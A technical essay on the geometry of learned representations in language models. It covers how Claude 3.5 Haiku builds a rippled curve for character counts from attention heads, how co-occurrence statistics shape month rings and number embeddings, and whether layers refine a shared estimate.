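A real head could not easily keep α fixed. It computes its weights with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each token's score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose the exponential is 50 for the newline and 1 for every other token. Each of the j other tokens then gets a weight of 1/(50 + j), which shrinks as the line grows. If tokens have 4.5 characters on average, the output is at 0.75 after 45 characters, 1.29 after 90 and 1.69 after 135. Equal steps in the count produce shrinking steps along the ray, so this head would separate small counts better than large ones.

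The heads in Haiku are cruder than the idealised one, and they divide the range between them. Gurnee and colleagues concentrated on the first two layers with attention heads, which they number 0 and 1. At the start of a line, each counting head attends only to the newline. After a number of tokens that varies by head, it begins to spread its attention over the most recent tokens.

To interpret what the heads write, they trained 150 probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, and compared every head's output with the probe directions. Head L0H1 attends to the newline for roughly the first four tokens. Over those tokens, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. This is a reasonable estimate, because three tokens have about 15 characters on average and seldom more than 30.

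Further along the line, L0H1 spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. Once the newline gets no attention, the line must have about eight tokens or more, and the output corresponds to a count of 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. Token lengths then correct this estimate, with tokens of fewer than four characters shifting it towards 10 to 35 and tokens of five or more shifting it above 40. While the newline still gets some attention, the output lies between the estimates for the start of the line and for later positions.

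L0H1 multiplies a rough number of tokens by a typical token length, then adjusts the result. It can do this only near its own switching point. At both 60 and 140 characters, it no longer attends to the newline and gives much the same output, so other heads have to distinguish these counts.

### Rays that sum to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts and plotted the averages in the principal components of the count probes. Each layer 0 head's outputs lay roughly along a ray, and the sum of the heads' outputs formed a curve. They then predicted the count by choosing the one whose probe responded most strongly to the summed output of five layer 0 heads, which gave an R² of 0.93.

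An illustration with invented numbers shows how straight pieces can add up to something bent. Suppose three heads write along three perpendicular directions. The output of head A rises from 0 to 1 as the count goes from 0 to 50, and then stays at 1. Head B does the same between 50 and 100, and head C between 100 and 150. Their sum passes through these points:

| Character count | Head A | Head B | Head C |
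|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 125 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The path follows three edges of a cube, with right-angled turns at 50 and 100. It bends through three dimensions, although each head's output stays on a single line. Neighbouring counts are 1/50 apart, whereas a single head whose output rose from 0 to 1 over the whole range would put them only 1/150 apart. If the heads' ranges overlapped, as they do in Haiku, the corners would be rounded.

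The three outputs in each row add up to the count divided by 50, so a linear probe could recover the count from this bent path without error. A linear probe does almost as well on Haiku's real curve, with an R² of 0.985 on the residual stream after layer 1.

Why does Haiku need several heads to make a curve? Suppose that a head gives the newline a share a of its attention and the remaining tokens the rest. Let n be the newline's vector, t the average vector of the other tokens, and W the matrix that the head applies to whatever it copies. The head then writes

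aWn + (1 − a)Wt = Wt + a(Wn − Wt)

For every value of a, this is a point on the straight line between Wt and Wn. The share a can depend on the count in a complicated way, and the softmax can make it drop suddenly at some count, but this changes only how fast the output moves along that straight line. In general, a head's output is a weighted average of its transformed inputs, so if the inputs lie on a line, the output does too.

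The argument is not conclusive. A head could trace a curve by mixing three very different vectors in proportions that changed along the line, and the curve would lie in the plane of those three. In Haiku, token lengths add some spread, and the layer 0 outputs are only approximately one-dimensional.

By layer 1, the residual stream already contains the curve from layer 0, so a single head there can write a curve, and the layer 1 heads in Haiku do. They again use token lengths, but they also use the estimate that layer 0 left at each position. With eleven heads from both layers, the R² rose to 0.97. The representation also became sharper over the first four layers, with each layer making the vectors for counts a few characters apart less similar. This part of the process looks like refinement of an existing estimate, so the two accounts can both apply to one factor.

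Because an MLP is nonlinear, it could in principle bend a ray into a curve by itself. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their account because the attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count representation. The MLPs still contribute, but the paper does not explain how.

### Why the curve ripples

The centroid curve for character counts in Haiku looks like a helix in its first three principal components and a more complicated twist in the next three. Each count's vector resembles those of its neighbours, points partly away from those of counts further off, and points partly towards those of counts further off still. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and explain it as a compromise between accuracy and space.

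If 150 counts lay along a ray with equal spacing, the longest vector would be 150 times the length of the shortest. Layer normalisation, which rescales every vector, would then remove most of the differences between them. The model could instead give each count its own perpendicular direction, but that would take 150 dimensions. A count of 42 would also be no closer to 43 than to 140, so a small error could turn 42 into 140 as easily as into 43. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbouring counts.

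A short calculation shows where the ripples come from. Let each value θ on a circle have the vector

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

All these vectors have length 1. Neighbouring values are √2 times as far apart as they would be on an ordinary circle of radius 1, because the second harmonic goes round twice as fast. The similarity of two vectors whose values differ by δ is

(1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5

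The similarity falls from 1 to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. It follows this pattern because there are only two harmonics. A narrow peak with similarity near zero everywhere else would require many more.

Gurnee and colleagues obtained the same effect by starting from an ideal pattern in 150 dimensions, where each vector resembles only its neighbours, and keeping the five dimensions that best reproduce it. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling all the others, and the points settled into a rippled curve. In Haiku, sines and cosines captured at most 10% less of the variance of the count curve than the same number of principal components, which capture the most variance possible.

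The paper calls rippled curves optimal in the sense that they best approximate a chosen pattern of similarity in a few dimensions. This doesn't show that training selected the curve for that reason. Random walks also produce waves under PCA, so the ripples are weak evidence of how the curve arose.

### Changing the count

Six principal components held 95% of the variance of Haiku's centroid curve. That is only slightly more than the 91% that the first six components of a long random walk hold, according to the formula in the previous section. Showing that the model uses these six dimensions requires changing them and measuring the effect on its output.

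Gurnee and colleagues first removed the leading components from the activations at one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply when the correct next token was a newline, and hardly at all otherwise. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size.

In a finer test, the researchers replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt with other counts. For each new count c, they subtracted the mean activation for the true count and added the mean activation for c, at three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens of the prompt. Changing the activations only within the six dimensions, a form of subspace patching, was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a line break.

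Both experiments test what later layers do with the finished curve, not whether the heads build it in the way described. Another experiment comes closer to testing this by interfering with the use of newlines as reference points. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted this string into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, these heads divided their attention between the newline and the string, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break.

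They then tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most moderately lowered the probability of a newline, originally 0.79, but left it as the top prediction. A few pairs, mainly ones that occur in code, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newlines caused more disruption, as one would expect if the heads count from the newlines.

### Building the distance to the end of the line

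Haiku also needs the number of characters remaining, which it computes by combining two curves. Each newline token encodes the width of the line it ends, using a curve much like the one for the current count. An attention head compares the two by multiplying the vectors at the current position and at the newline by separate matrices, then taking the inner product of the results as the attention score.

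A ring illustrates why curvature helps. If the count is at angle θ and the line width is at angle φ, the head's matrices can turn one ring by a fixed angle a, which makes the score proportional to cos(φ − θ − a). The score is then highest when the width exceeds the count by a certain amount, whatever the width is. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the matrices could only stretch and shift them, so the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

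Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku that build a representation from parts in this way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for character count and line width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a head's matrices were applied, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. A single head could not distinguish 5 characters left from 17, because its output was about the same for both. Three heads with different offsets together covered the range. Each head's output lay almost along a line, and the sum of the three outputs formed a two-dimensional curve.

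Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word were represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has a similar arrangement. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked it to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three heads in layer 18 whose outputs grew at different, overlapping stages of the sentence and were strongest together just before the end. When the prompt instead contained random strings of equal length, the curves for the current position and the target length lined up inside these heads, much as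 they do in Haiku. This supports the part of the account in which heads compare two curves, but it doesn't show how Llama builds them.

### When the curve appears during training

If the curve helps a model predict line breaks, the curve and the ability should emerge together in training. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, tested this with a small transformer that learned to break lines in synthetic text of a fixed width. The model improved suddenly, in what Chaudhari calls a phase change, mainly because an ordered, one-dimensional manifold for the character count appeared. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but it damaged the predictions more and more as the manifold approached its final shape.

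The attention weights changed in only a few directions during the transition, and for a while the loss curved downwards along one direction. Chaudhari interprets this as an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is locally flat but decreases in some directions. Training slows down near such a point until the weights move far enough in one of those directions. The transition also took longer when the initial weights were smaller, which fits this explanation if there is a saddle point where all the weights are zero.

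A model can improve suddenly without any single head changing suddenly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments on a different skill, copying repeated patterns, in which many heads improved gradually and their contributions added up to a sharp transition in the model. A curve made up of several heads' outputs could form in the same way. Chaudhari's results show that the small model came to depend on the curve as it learned the task, but they don't show that its heads write rays like those in Haiku.

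### Curve detectors in an image network

Researchers found a continuous quantity divided among several units before they studied counting. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons in InceptionV1, an image classification network, that respond to curved lines. Orientation is periodic, and each neuron responds to a limited range of orientations.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these neurons with ten features they found in Haiku using a crosscoder, a cross-layer relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active over its own range of character counts, and the ranges widen as the count increases. For most counts, two features are active. The sum of the ten features closely reproduces the centroid curve, with slight kinks where activity shifts from one feature to the next.

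*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues against reading such a set of units in InceptionV1 as a collection of separate parts. A sparse autoencoder describes activations with single directions, so it tends to cut a curve into pieces. The paper's method uses blocks of several directions, and one block can hold a whole curve. In a test on artificial data with known manifolds, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

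When applied to InceptionV1, the method found one continuous manifold from which all the curve detectors take their values, along with further harmonics of orientation. Gorton had already seen ripples in the curve detectors in 2024, which Olah had predicted. The separate detectors are therefore different readings of a single manifold, and we can't infer from their number how earlier layers produced it. Similarly, the ten features in Haiku divide up the finished curve and don't show how it was built. The evidence that Haiku builds the curve from parts comes from the attention heads.

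### Other models and other factors

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads because its weights are not public, so they have searched for the curve in open-weight models. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and trained linear probes to predict the character count at every layer of seven models. The best R² was between 0.72 and 0.87 in five of them, but only 0.49 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.36 in GPT-2.

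The best layer ranged from layer 3 in a small Pythia model to layer 18 in Gemma 3 4B, so most of these models must do something more, or something different, after the stage at which Haiku's count is already accurate. Three principal components usually captured at least 94% of the variance of the centroid curve. Sinii and Balagansky describe their probe results as correlational and did not break the curve down into the outputs of attention heads.

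In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix-like curve at layer 5 of one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the curve's three main directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. They then trained a small set of additional weights to bring the curve closer to a perfect helix, without any training on the model's predictions. The average error in the position of line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3.

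But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error was still 12.9. Training on the helix had evidently changed other directions too, and most of the benefit came from those changes. Llama needs the three directions for good line breaks, but it also uses information outside them.

The choice of factor also limits what the Haiku study can establish. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations by character count, which produces a curve for the count even if the model represents a slightly different variable. They first probed for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width, and made little progress until they used the sparse features to decide what to measure. Some features that are active at the same character counts also respond to line width, so the count alone does not fully describe them.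 How Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines remains unknown.

Character count also suits this view unusually well, because attention heads are good at gathering and adding. Computing the frequency of a sine wave requires a nonlinear step that the counting heads do not perform, and so does modular addition, where the result wraps around.

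## The view that the shape comes from the input data

Unlike character counts, which attention heads have to add up, each month has its own token, so the twelve embeddings can already form a ring before any layer acts on them. On the view that the shape comes from the data, training arranges them this way because of how people write about months. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, argues that nearby months tend to appear in similar contexts, and that a model that captures this regularity efficiently will arrange them in a cycle.

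*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the shape from word counts. This derivation explains why the months form a circle and not some other closed loop, which similar contexts alone don't explain.

### Why equal intervals give waves

Their proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which have no layers. These models give each word one vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window, and P_i and P_j their individual probabilities. The association between the two words is

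M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

M_ij is 0 if words i and j occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Training makes the inner product of the two words' vectors approximately equal to M_ij, as far as the number of dimensions allows. The principal components of the vectors are then the eigenvectors of M, the patterns that M only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and its square root determines the size of the component.

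Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that March and April are as closely associated as October and November. Each row of the 12 × 12 matrix is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always sines and cosines.

A simple case shows why. Give each month an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour, and 0 with every other month. Let v(k) be a wave that completes j whole turns over the year, such as cos(30jk°), where k numbers the months. Multiplying the wave by the matrix gives, for month k,

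v(k) + 0.5v(k − 1) + 0.5v(k + 1) = (1 + cos 30j°) v(k)

The two neighbours add up to 2v(k) cos 30j°, by the same identity that gave the frequency of a sine wave from three samples. The result is the original wave multiplied by 1 + cos 30j°, so that factor is the eigenvalue.

The eigenvalues for harmonics 0, 1 and 2 are 2, 1.866 and 1.5, and they continue to fall to 0 at harmonic 6. Harmonic 0 is the same for every month, so subtracting the mean removes it. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the sine and cosine of harmonic 1, which place the months on a circle of radius 0.56. In the next two dimensions, the months go twice around a circle of radius 0.5. A plot of the first two components shows a perfect circle, but those components hold only 37% of the variance and the next two hold 30%, so the full curve is far from flat.

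Changing the 0.5 to another number, or adding associations at longer intervals, leaves the waves the same but changes their eigenvalues, which can change their order. If each month were associated only with the month half a year away, the even harmonics would have the largest eigenvalues. The circle comes first only if the association falls off smoothly with the interval.

In English Wikipedia it does. Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences in 2.72 billion words and found that the association between months depends mainly on the interval and falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows. The association of a month with itself does not fit this curve, but that is harmless, since adding a constant along the diagonal raises all the eigenvalues equally. For an exponential fall and many equally spaced values, the variance in harmonic n is proportional to

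1 / (1 + (πσn)²)

where σ measures how far the association reaches, in units of half a period. As σ grows, the shares of the harmonics approach those of a closed random walk, so their sizes may not distinguish this explanation from mere smoothness.

### Changing the statistics

Irregularities in the data allow a stricter test, because an explanation based on word counts predicts where the curve should be distorted. The word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 form an open curve with kinks at the two world wars, where a random smooth curve would not be expected to bend. Wikipedia has a great many articles about those years, which breaks the rule that only the interval between years matters.

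"May" is out of place for a different reason. It is also an auxiliary verb, so its word embedding reflects both meanings, and Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they fitted the PCA. When they gave the language model Gemma 2 2B the word alone, "May" was off the circle in every layer. When the word followed "The month of the year is", the distortion shrank in later layers. The layers therefore corrected the position of "May" when the context made its meaning clear, but the other months did not need this correction to form a circle.

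In a more drastic test, the researchers set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together no more often than chance, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. This removed the direct evidence for the ring, but the months (again without "May") still formed a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" less often. If each seasonal word has a time of year t_i, and the probability of every such word rises and falls around its time in the same way, the association between two words depends only on the difference between their times. The full matrix for seasonal words is therefore also circulant, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. Changing 144 entries hardly affects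 these eigenvalues. With 25,000 dimensions, the embeddings could have reproduced the zeros, but with 1,000 they can capture only the main patterns of the matrix, including the season.

Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. The ring therefore reflects a regularity across much of the vocabulary and doesn't depend on sentences that list months.

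*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses artificial data with a known underlying shape to train autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. The correlations between features follow a circle (as with the months of the year), a figure of eight or a sphere. When the compressed form had two or three dimensions, networks with a nonlinear step arranged the features in much the same way as purely linear ones, which can do no better than PCA. With eight dimensions, the arrangements differed because the nonlinear networks fit many features into limited space in another way. Features are therefore more likely to take their shape from the data's correlations when there are few dimensions.

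### Spirals of position

A similar argument applies to the position of a token in the sequence. Some transformers, including GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so position is present at layer 0. These learned vectors start out random, whereas the original 2017 transformer used fixed vectors of sines and cosines, so any spiral in those is the designers' work.

Trained position vectors have a regular structure. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) computes the inner product of every pair of position vectors in several well-known models. In the newer and better models, the result depends mostly on the distance between the two positions. The matrix of inner products is therefore nearly constant along each diagonal, which makes it approximately a Toeplitz matrix, similar to a circulant matrix but without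 the wraparound. This is expected if the relation between two words depends on how far apart they are and seldom on where they appear in the passage.

If the inner products depended only on distance, the possible shapes would be very limited. All the vectors would have the same length, and the same rotation would carry each vector to the next. A rotation in many dimensions splits into rotations in separate planes, apart from any directions it leaves fixed or reverses, so the positions would go round a circle in each plane, at a different speed in each. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) therefore describes the general shape as a hypertorus, a combination of several circles. A helix is a limiting case, in which one circle is so large that the positions cover only a short, almost straight part of it.

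Measured position vectors do form spirals. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) compares them with the fixed vectors of the original transformer. Both have sinusoidal patterns, but the learned vectors vary more smoothly from one position to the next, take up fewer dimensions and contain more low frequencies.

Some transformers have no position vectors. In Llama 2 and BLOOM, position affects only the attention scores, so at layer 0 a word has the same vector wherever it appears in the text. If a spiral of positions appears later in such a model, the layers must have produced it.

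### Peaks without remainder classes

The embeddings of numbers also appear to support the data view. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the integers from 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3. They took the Fourier transform of the embeddings along the number line and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The peaks occurred in every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, recurrent language models such as Mamba, and the classical word vectors GloVe and FastText. The Fourier transform of how often each number occurs in the training text has the same peaks, presumably because people like to write round numbers.

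A peak at period 10 suggests that the embeddings represent the last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each number's remainder after division by 10 and by other divisors. They used models with about 300 million parameters, all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. The table gives the last-digit scores under two optimisers (methods of adjusting a model's weights during training), Muon and AdamW. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are linear recurrent networks, which update their memory by a simpler rule.

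| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

Word2vec and PPMI word vectors trained on the same text scored 29.3 and 27.1. The LSTM had a higher Fourier peak at period 10 than the transformer, but the last digits could not be decoded from it.

An example that Fu and colleagues use in a proof shows how this can happen. Write each number as n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, and give it an embedding with a single coordinate:

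e(n) = r + Bm

If B is 0.01, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.99 and those ending in 4 start at 4, so a probe can separate all ten classes. When B is 1, 500 has the embedding 50 + 0, 491 has 49 + 1, and so on down to 419, which has 41 + 9. These ten numbers all have the embedding 50, although their last digits differ. The best possible classifier would be right for only 10.9% of the numbers, compared with 10% for guessing.

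The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases because it measures how far apart the ten class averages are, and changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount. It does not measure how widely the numbers within each class are scattered. Similarly, the centroids can form a clean ring even when the individual activations are noisy. In the LSTM, the scatter in the relevant directions was so large that the ratio of between-class to within-class variance along the best direction was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

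The peaks need only the frequencies of the numbers, so Fu and colleagues altered the training text to find out where the decodable classes come from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the transformer's embeddings kept their peaks, but the probes performed no better than chance. When they swapped the numbers in one text for those in another, keeping the numbers' order but breaking their connection with the surrounding words, the score for the last digit dropped from 85.4 to 28.8. When each training sequence contained at most one number, so that numbers could not influence each other, the score was 45.0. The classes therefore depend on which words and which other numbers occur near a number.

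These results support the data view, but the architecture can also affect a curve that is already present in the embeddings at layer 0. During training, the errors that adjust the embeddings pass back through the layers above them. The LSTM and the transformer were trained on the same text with the same tokens, but last digits could be decoded only from the transformer's embeddings.

The shape can also depend on how the data is split into tokens. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split longer ones into groups of three digits, so the model had to compute each group of the answer modulo 1000. Peaks at the expected periods appeared with both optimisers, and the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be decoded almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the task required no modular arithmetic. The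 peaks then varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and decoding accuracy for the remainders stayed near chance.

### A pitch helix from recordings

Musicians treat notes an octave apart as versions of the same note, and psychologists draw pitch as a helix that rises with frequency and makes one turn per octave. In *Learning the Helix Topology of Musical Pitch*, Lostanlen, Sridhar and colleagues (2019) recovered this helix without a neural network, using 1,212 recordings of single notes on several instruments.

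They measured the loudness of each note in 72 frequency bands, 24 to the octave, and computed the correlation between each pair of bands across the recordings. They then linked each band to the three bands it correlated with most strongly. They defined the distance between two bands as the length of the shortest path through these links, and used an algorithm called Isomap to place the bands in three dimensions while preserving these distances. The bands lay on a helix, with each turn covering one octave, although the method was given no information about octaves.

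A note with fundamental frequency f also has components at 2f, 3f and so on, so the bands at f and 2f tend to be loud in the same recordings. This correlation pulls bands an octave apart closer together. Neighbouring bands are also correlated, and the two correlations together produce the helix.

The helix disappeared when the recordings lacked this regularity. Trumpet notes, which have strong upper components, produced a helix on their own. For harp notes, which have little energy at 2f, the bands lay along a straight line. Spoken vowels gave a partial circle in the middle of the frequency range, and street noise from New York showed no correlation across octaves.

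The shape also depended on how the researchers processed the sound. With two links per band instead of three, the helix became a set of separate loops joined at one note. With five, it became more tangled because notes a fourth or a fifth apart were also linked. On a linear loudness scale, only the lowest octave formed a circle. The shape of the data therefore depends on the measure of similarity, and a trained network may use a different one.

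A larger gap separates this helix from one inside a transformer. The points on the helix are frequency bands, not notes, and measuring the loudness in a band already combines many audio samples nonlinearly. A model with one sample per token would have to compute that loudness in its layers before any correlation between bands could matter. Finding out whether music models contain such a helix would require measurements on those models.

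### Factors that no token names

Training can directly arrange the embeddings for months, numbers and positions, but character counts have no embeddings of their own. The circulant argument explains what shape a set of vectors should have, but it doesn't cover moving information between positions, which only attention can do.

Even so, the data may constrain the curve the layers build. If the required similarity between two character counts depends mainly on their difference, the similarity matrix is close to Toeplitz, and the circulant argument applies with open ends instead of a closed loop. Gurnee and colleagues used essentially this kind of calculation to explain the ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Karkada and colleagues also list the character count among the curves their principle should cover, although their own measurements concern words and dates.

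Some of those measurements involve a quantity that no single token represents. Gemma 2 2B splits a year into separate digits, so no single embedding represents 1776, and the layers have to use attention to combine the four digits. The activations at the last digit still form a curve much like the one that Karkada and colleagues predicted from the co-occurrence of whole years in Wikipedia. The individual digits also affect the activations, since those for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more similar than predicted.

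A language model can even form a shape from statistics that exist only in the prompt. Park and colleagues (2025) gave language models long lists of words produced by a random walk on a grid of words, so that words in neighbouring cells often followed each other. The models' representations of the words came to resemble the grid, which the embeddings could not have contained already. Karkada and colleagues calculated the geometry that co-occurrence would produce for such a grid and found the same distortion at the edges that Park and colleagues had reported. They suggest that the layers estimate the co-occurrences from the prompt and do something like word2vec's matrix factorisation, but they did not look for this mechanism inside a model.

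The sine wave shows how the two contributions can fit together. For three consecutive samples of sin(wt + p), the product of two neighbouring samples, averaged over all phases p, is ½ cos w, and the average product of the first and third is ½ cos 2w. As the frequency w rises from 0 to π, the point with these two coordinates moves along a parabola, like the first two components of a random walk. Longer patches add cos 3w, cos 4w and so on, which give the curve ripples.

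The formulas for these averages come entirely from the waves. But the averages of the samples themselves are zero at every frequency, so a curve appears only when some component multiplies samples together or does something equivalent. A layer with a different nonlinear function could produce a different curve from the same waves.

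## The view that layers refine a shared estimate

On the view that layers refine a shared estimate, many layers each make a small correction to an estimate of the same quantity, and the curve representing that quantity gradually becomes cleaner. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, layer 0 produces a usable character count and layer 1 sharpens it. If most layers worked this way, we could not name one layer as the origin of a curve.

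The idea comes from work on residual networks, a family that includes transformers. In 2016, Veit and colleagues proposed that these networks behave like ensembles of shallower networks, whose members work independently and whose errors average out. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2018), Jastrzębski and colleagues instead described residual networks as performing iterative inference, in which each layer starts from the estimate that the previous layers left.

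### Averaging and correcting

Suppose n layers each estimate a character count z, and the estimate of layer i is z + e_i, where the errors e_i are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, or nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the average has variance

nσ² / n² = σ² / n

If each layer's estimate is typically off by 10 characters, the variance is 100. Averaging the estimates from 25 layers reduces the variance to 4, so the typical error falls to 2 characters.

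Correlated errors do not cancel so well. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

σ² (r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.2, the 25 layers have a typical error of 4.8 characters instead of 2, and no number of layers could bring it below 4.5. This might happen if all the layers relied on the same misleading token.

If each layer instead corrects a fixed fraction of the remaining error, the error falls exponentially with the number of layers. For example, if each layer removes a tenth of the remaining error, 0.9²⁵ or about 7% of the original error is left after 25 layers, so an error of 10 characters shrinks to 0.7. But each layer needs some evidence of how far the current estimate is from the truth.

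### How updates and loss change with depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways language models might use their layers. In what the paper calls compositional assembly, each layer builds something new from earlier results. In procedural assembly, the layers follow a smooth path in small steps, and a deeper model follows it more precisely. In ensemble averaging, many layers approximate the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

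They ran Pythia-410m, an open-weight model with 24 layers, on web text and measured the angle between the residual stream before and after each layer. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers each turned it by a similar, much smaller angle of around 26 degrees. The other 0.4% hardly changed in most of the middle layers, and those the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents.

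In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the residual stream less, and the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models gave broadly similar results. Under compositional assembly, we would expect a deeper model to repeat the steps of a shallower one and then add more, without the individual steps shrinking.

Small updates are compatible with both a smooth path and averaging. But on a smooth path, updates from neighbouring layers should point in similar directions, and Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between them.

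Layers with a common target can still write in almost unrelated directions. Suppose each of n layers writes (F + e_i)/n, where F is the shared result and e_i is an independent error three times as long as F. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between two updates is then about 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees. The updates add up to F plus an error that is 3/√n times as long as F, which is 0.61 for 24 layers and 0.31 for 96.

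Liu and colleagues also fitted a formula to 203 published results from the Chinchilla family of language models:

L = A/m^a + B/n^b + C/D^c + L₀

Here L is the loss, m the width of the residual stream, n the number of layers and D the number of training tokens, and the fit determines the other values. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the number of layers roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth. Leaving the first and last layers out of the count gave a b of 1.1 ± 0.2.

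If layers average their estimates, the exponent should be 1, because the error in the final activation shrinks as 1/√n and the loss near its minimum grows with the square of this error. If layers follow a smooth path, the exponent should be 3 once training has finished. Each step then has an error proportional to 1/n², n independent errors of this size add up to about 1/n^1.5, and squaring this gives 1/n³.

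To check these predictions, Liu and colleagues trained small attention-free residual networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When all 128 layers had the same weights, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose from about 1 to 3 during training. When each layer had independent random weights, the exponent stayed near 1, and the updates resembled those in language models.

When the target predictions were sharply peaked, training was slow and had not finished, so the smooth case also gave an exponent near 1. The exponent alone therefore can't rule out a smooth path in a language model that still has more to learn. The weak correlation between updates makes averaging more likely, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism might produce the same results.

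They also allow for a compromise in which groups of layers have different jobs and averaging happens within each group. The character count could then first appear in one group and become more accurate there. Their measurements cover the whole residual stream and the total loss, so a small curve could form in just two layers without noticeably changing either measurement.

### Where a concept forms

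Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, proposes a way to mark the range of layers over which a concept forms. The method starts with two classes of text, such as credible and not credible, and measures their separation after each layer l:

S(l) = ‖a(l) − b(l)‖ / √(½(V_a(l) + V_b(l)))

The vectors a(l) and b(l) are the mean activations of the two classes, and V_a(l) and V_b(l) are the total variances within each class. S(l) is large if the classes are far apart compared with their internal scatter.

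Henry plots S(l) against depth, finds its peaks, and divides all the layers into concept allocation zones, with a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. Henry then ranks the zones using a score based on the height of the peak, the width of the zone, and how strongly the activations at the peak vary along a single direction.

The study covers 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, from eight families including Pythia, GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. Its seven concepts are credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. On average, a concept had 2.2 zones per model. Causation had three zones in OPT-2.7B, with peaks at layers 1, 4 and 23, but only one in GPT-2-XL, where it covered all 48 layers.

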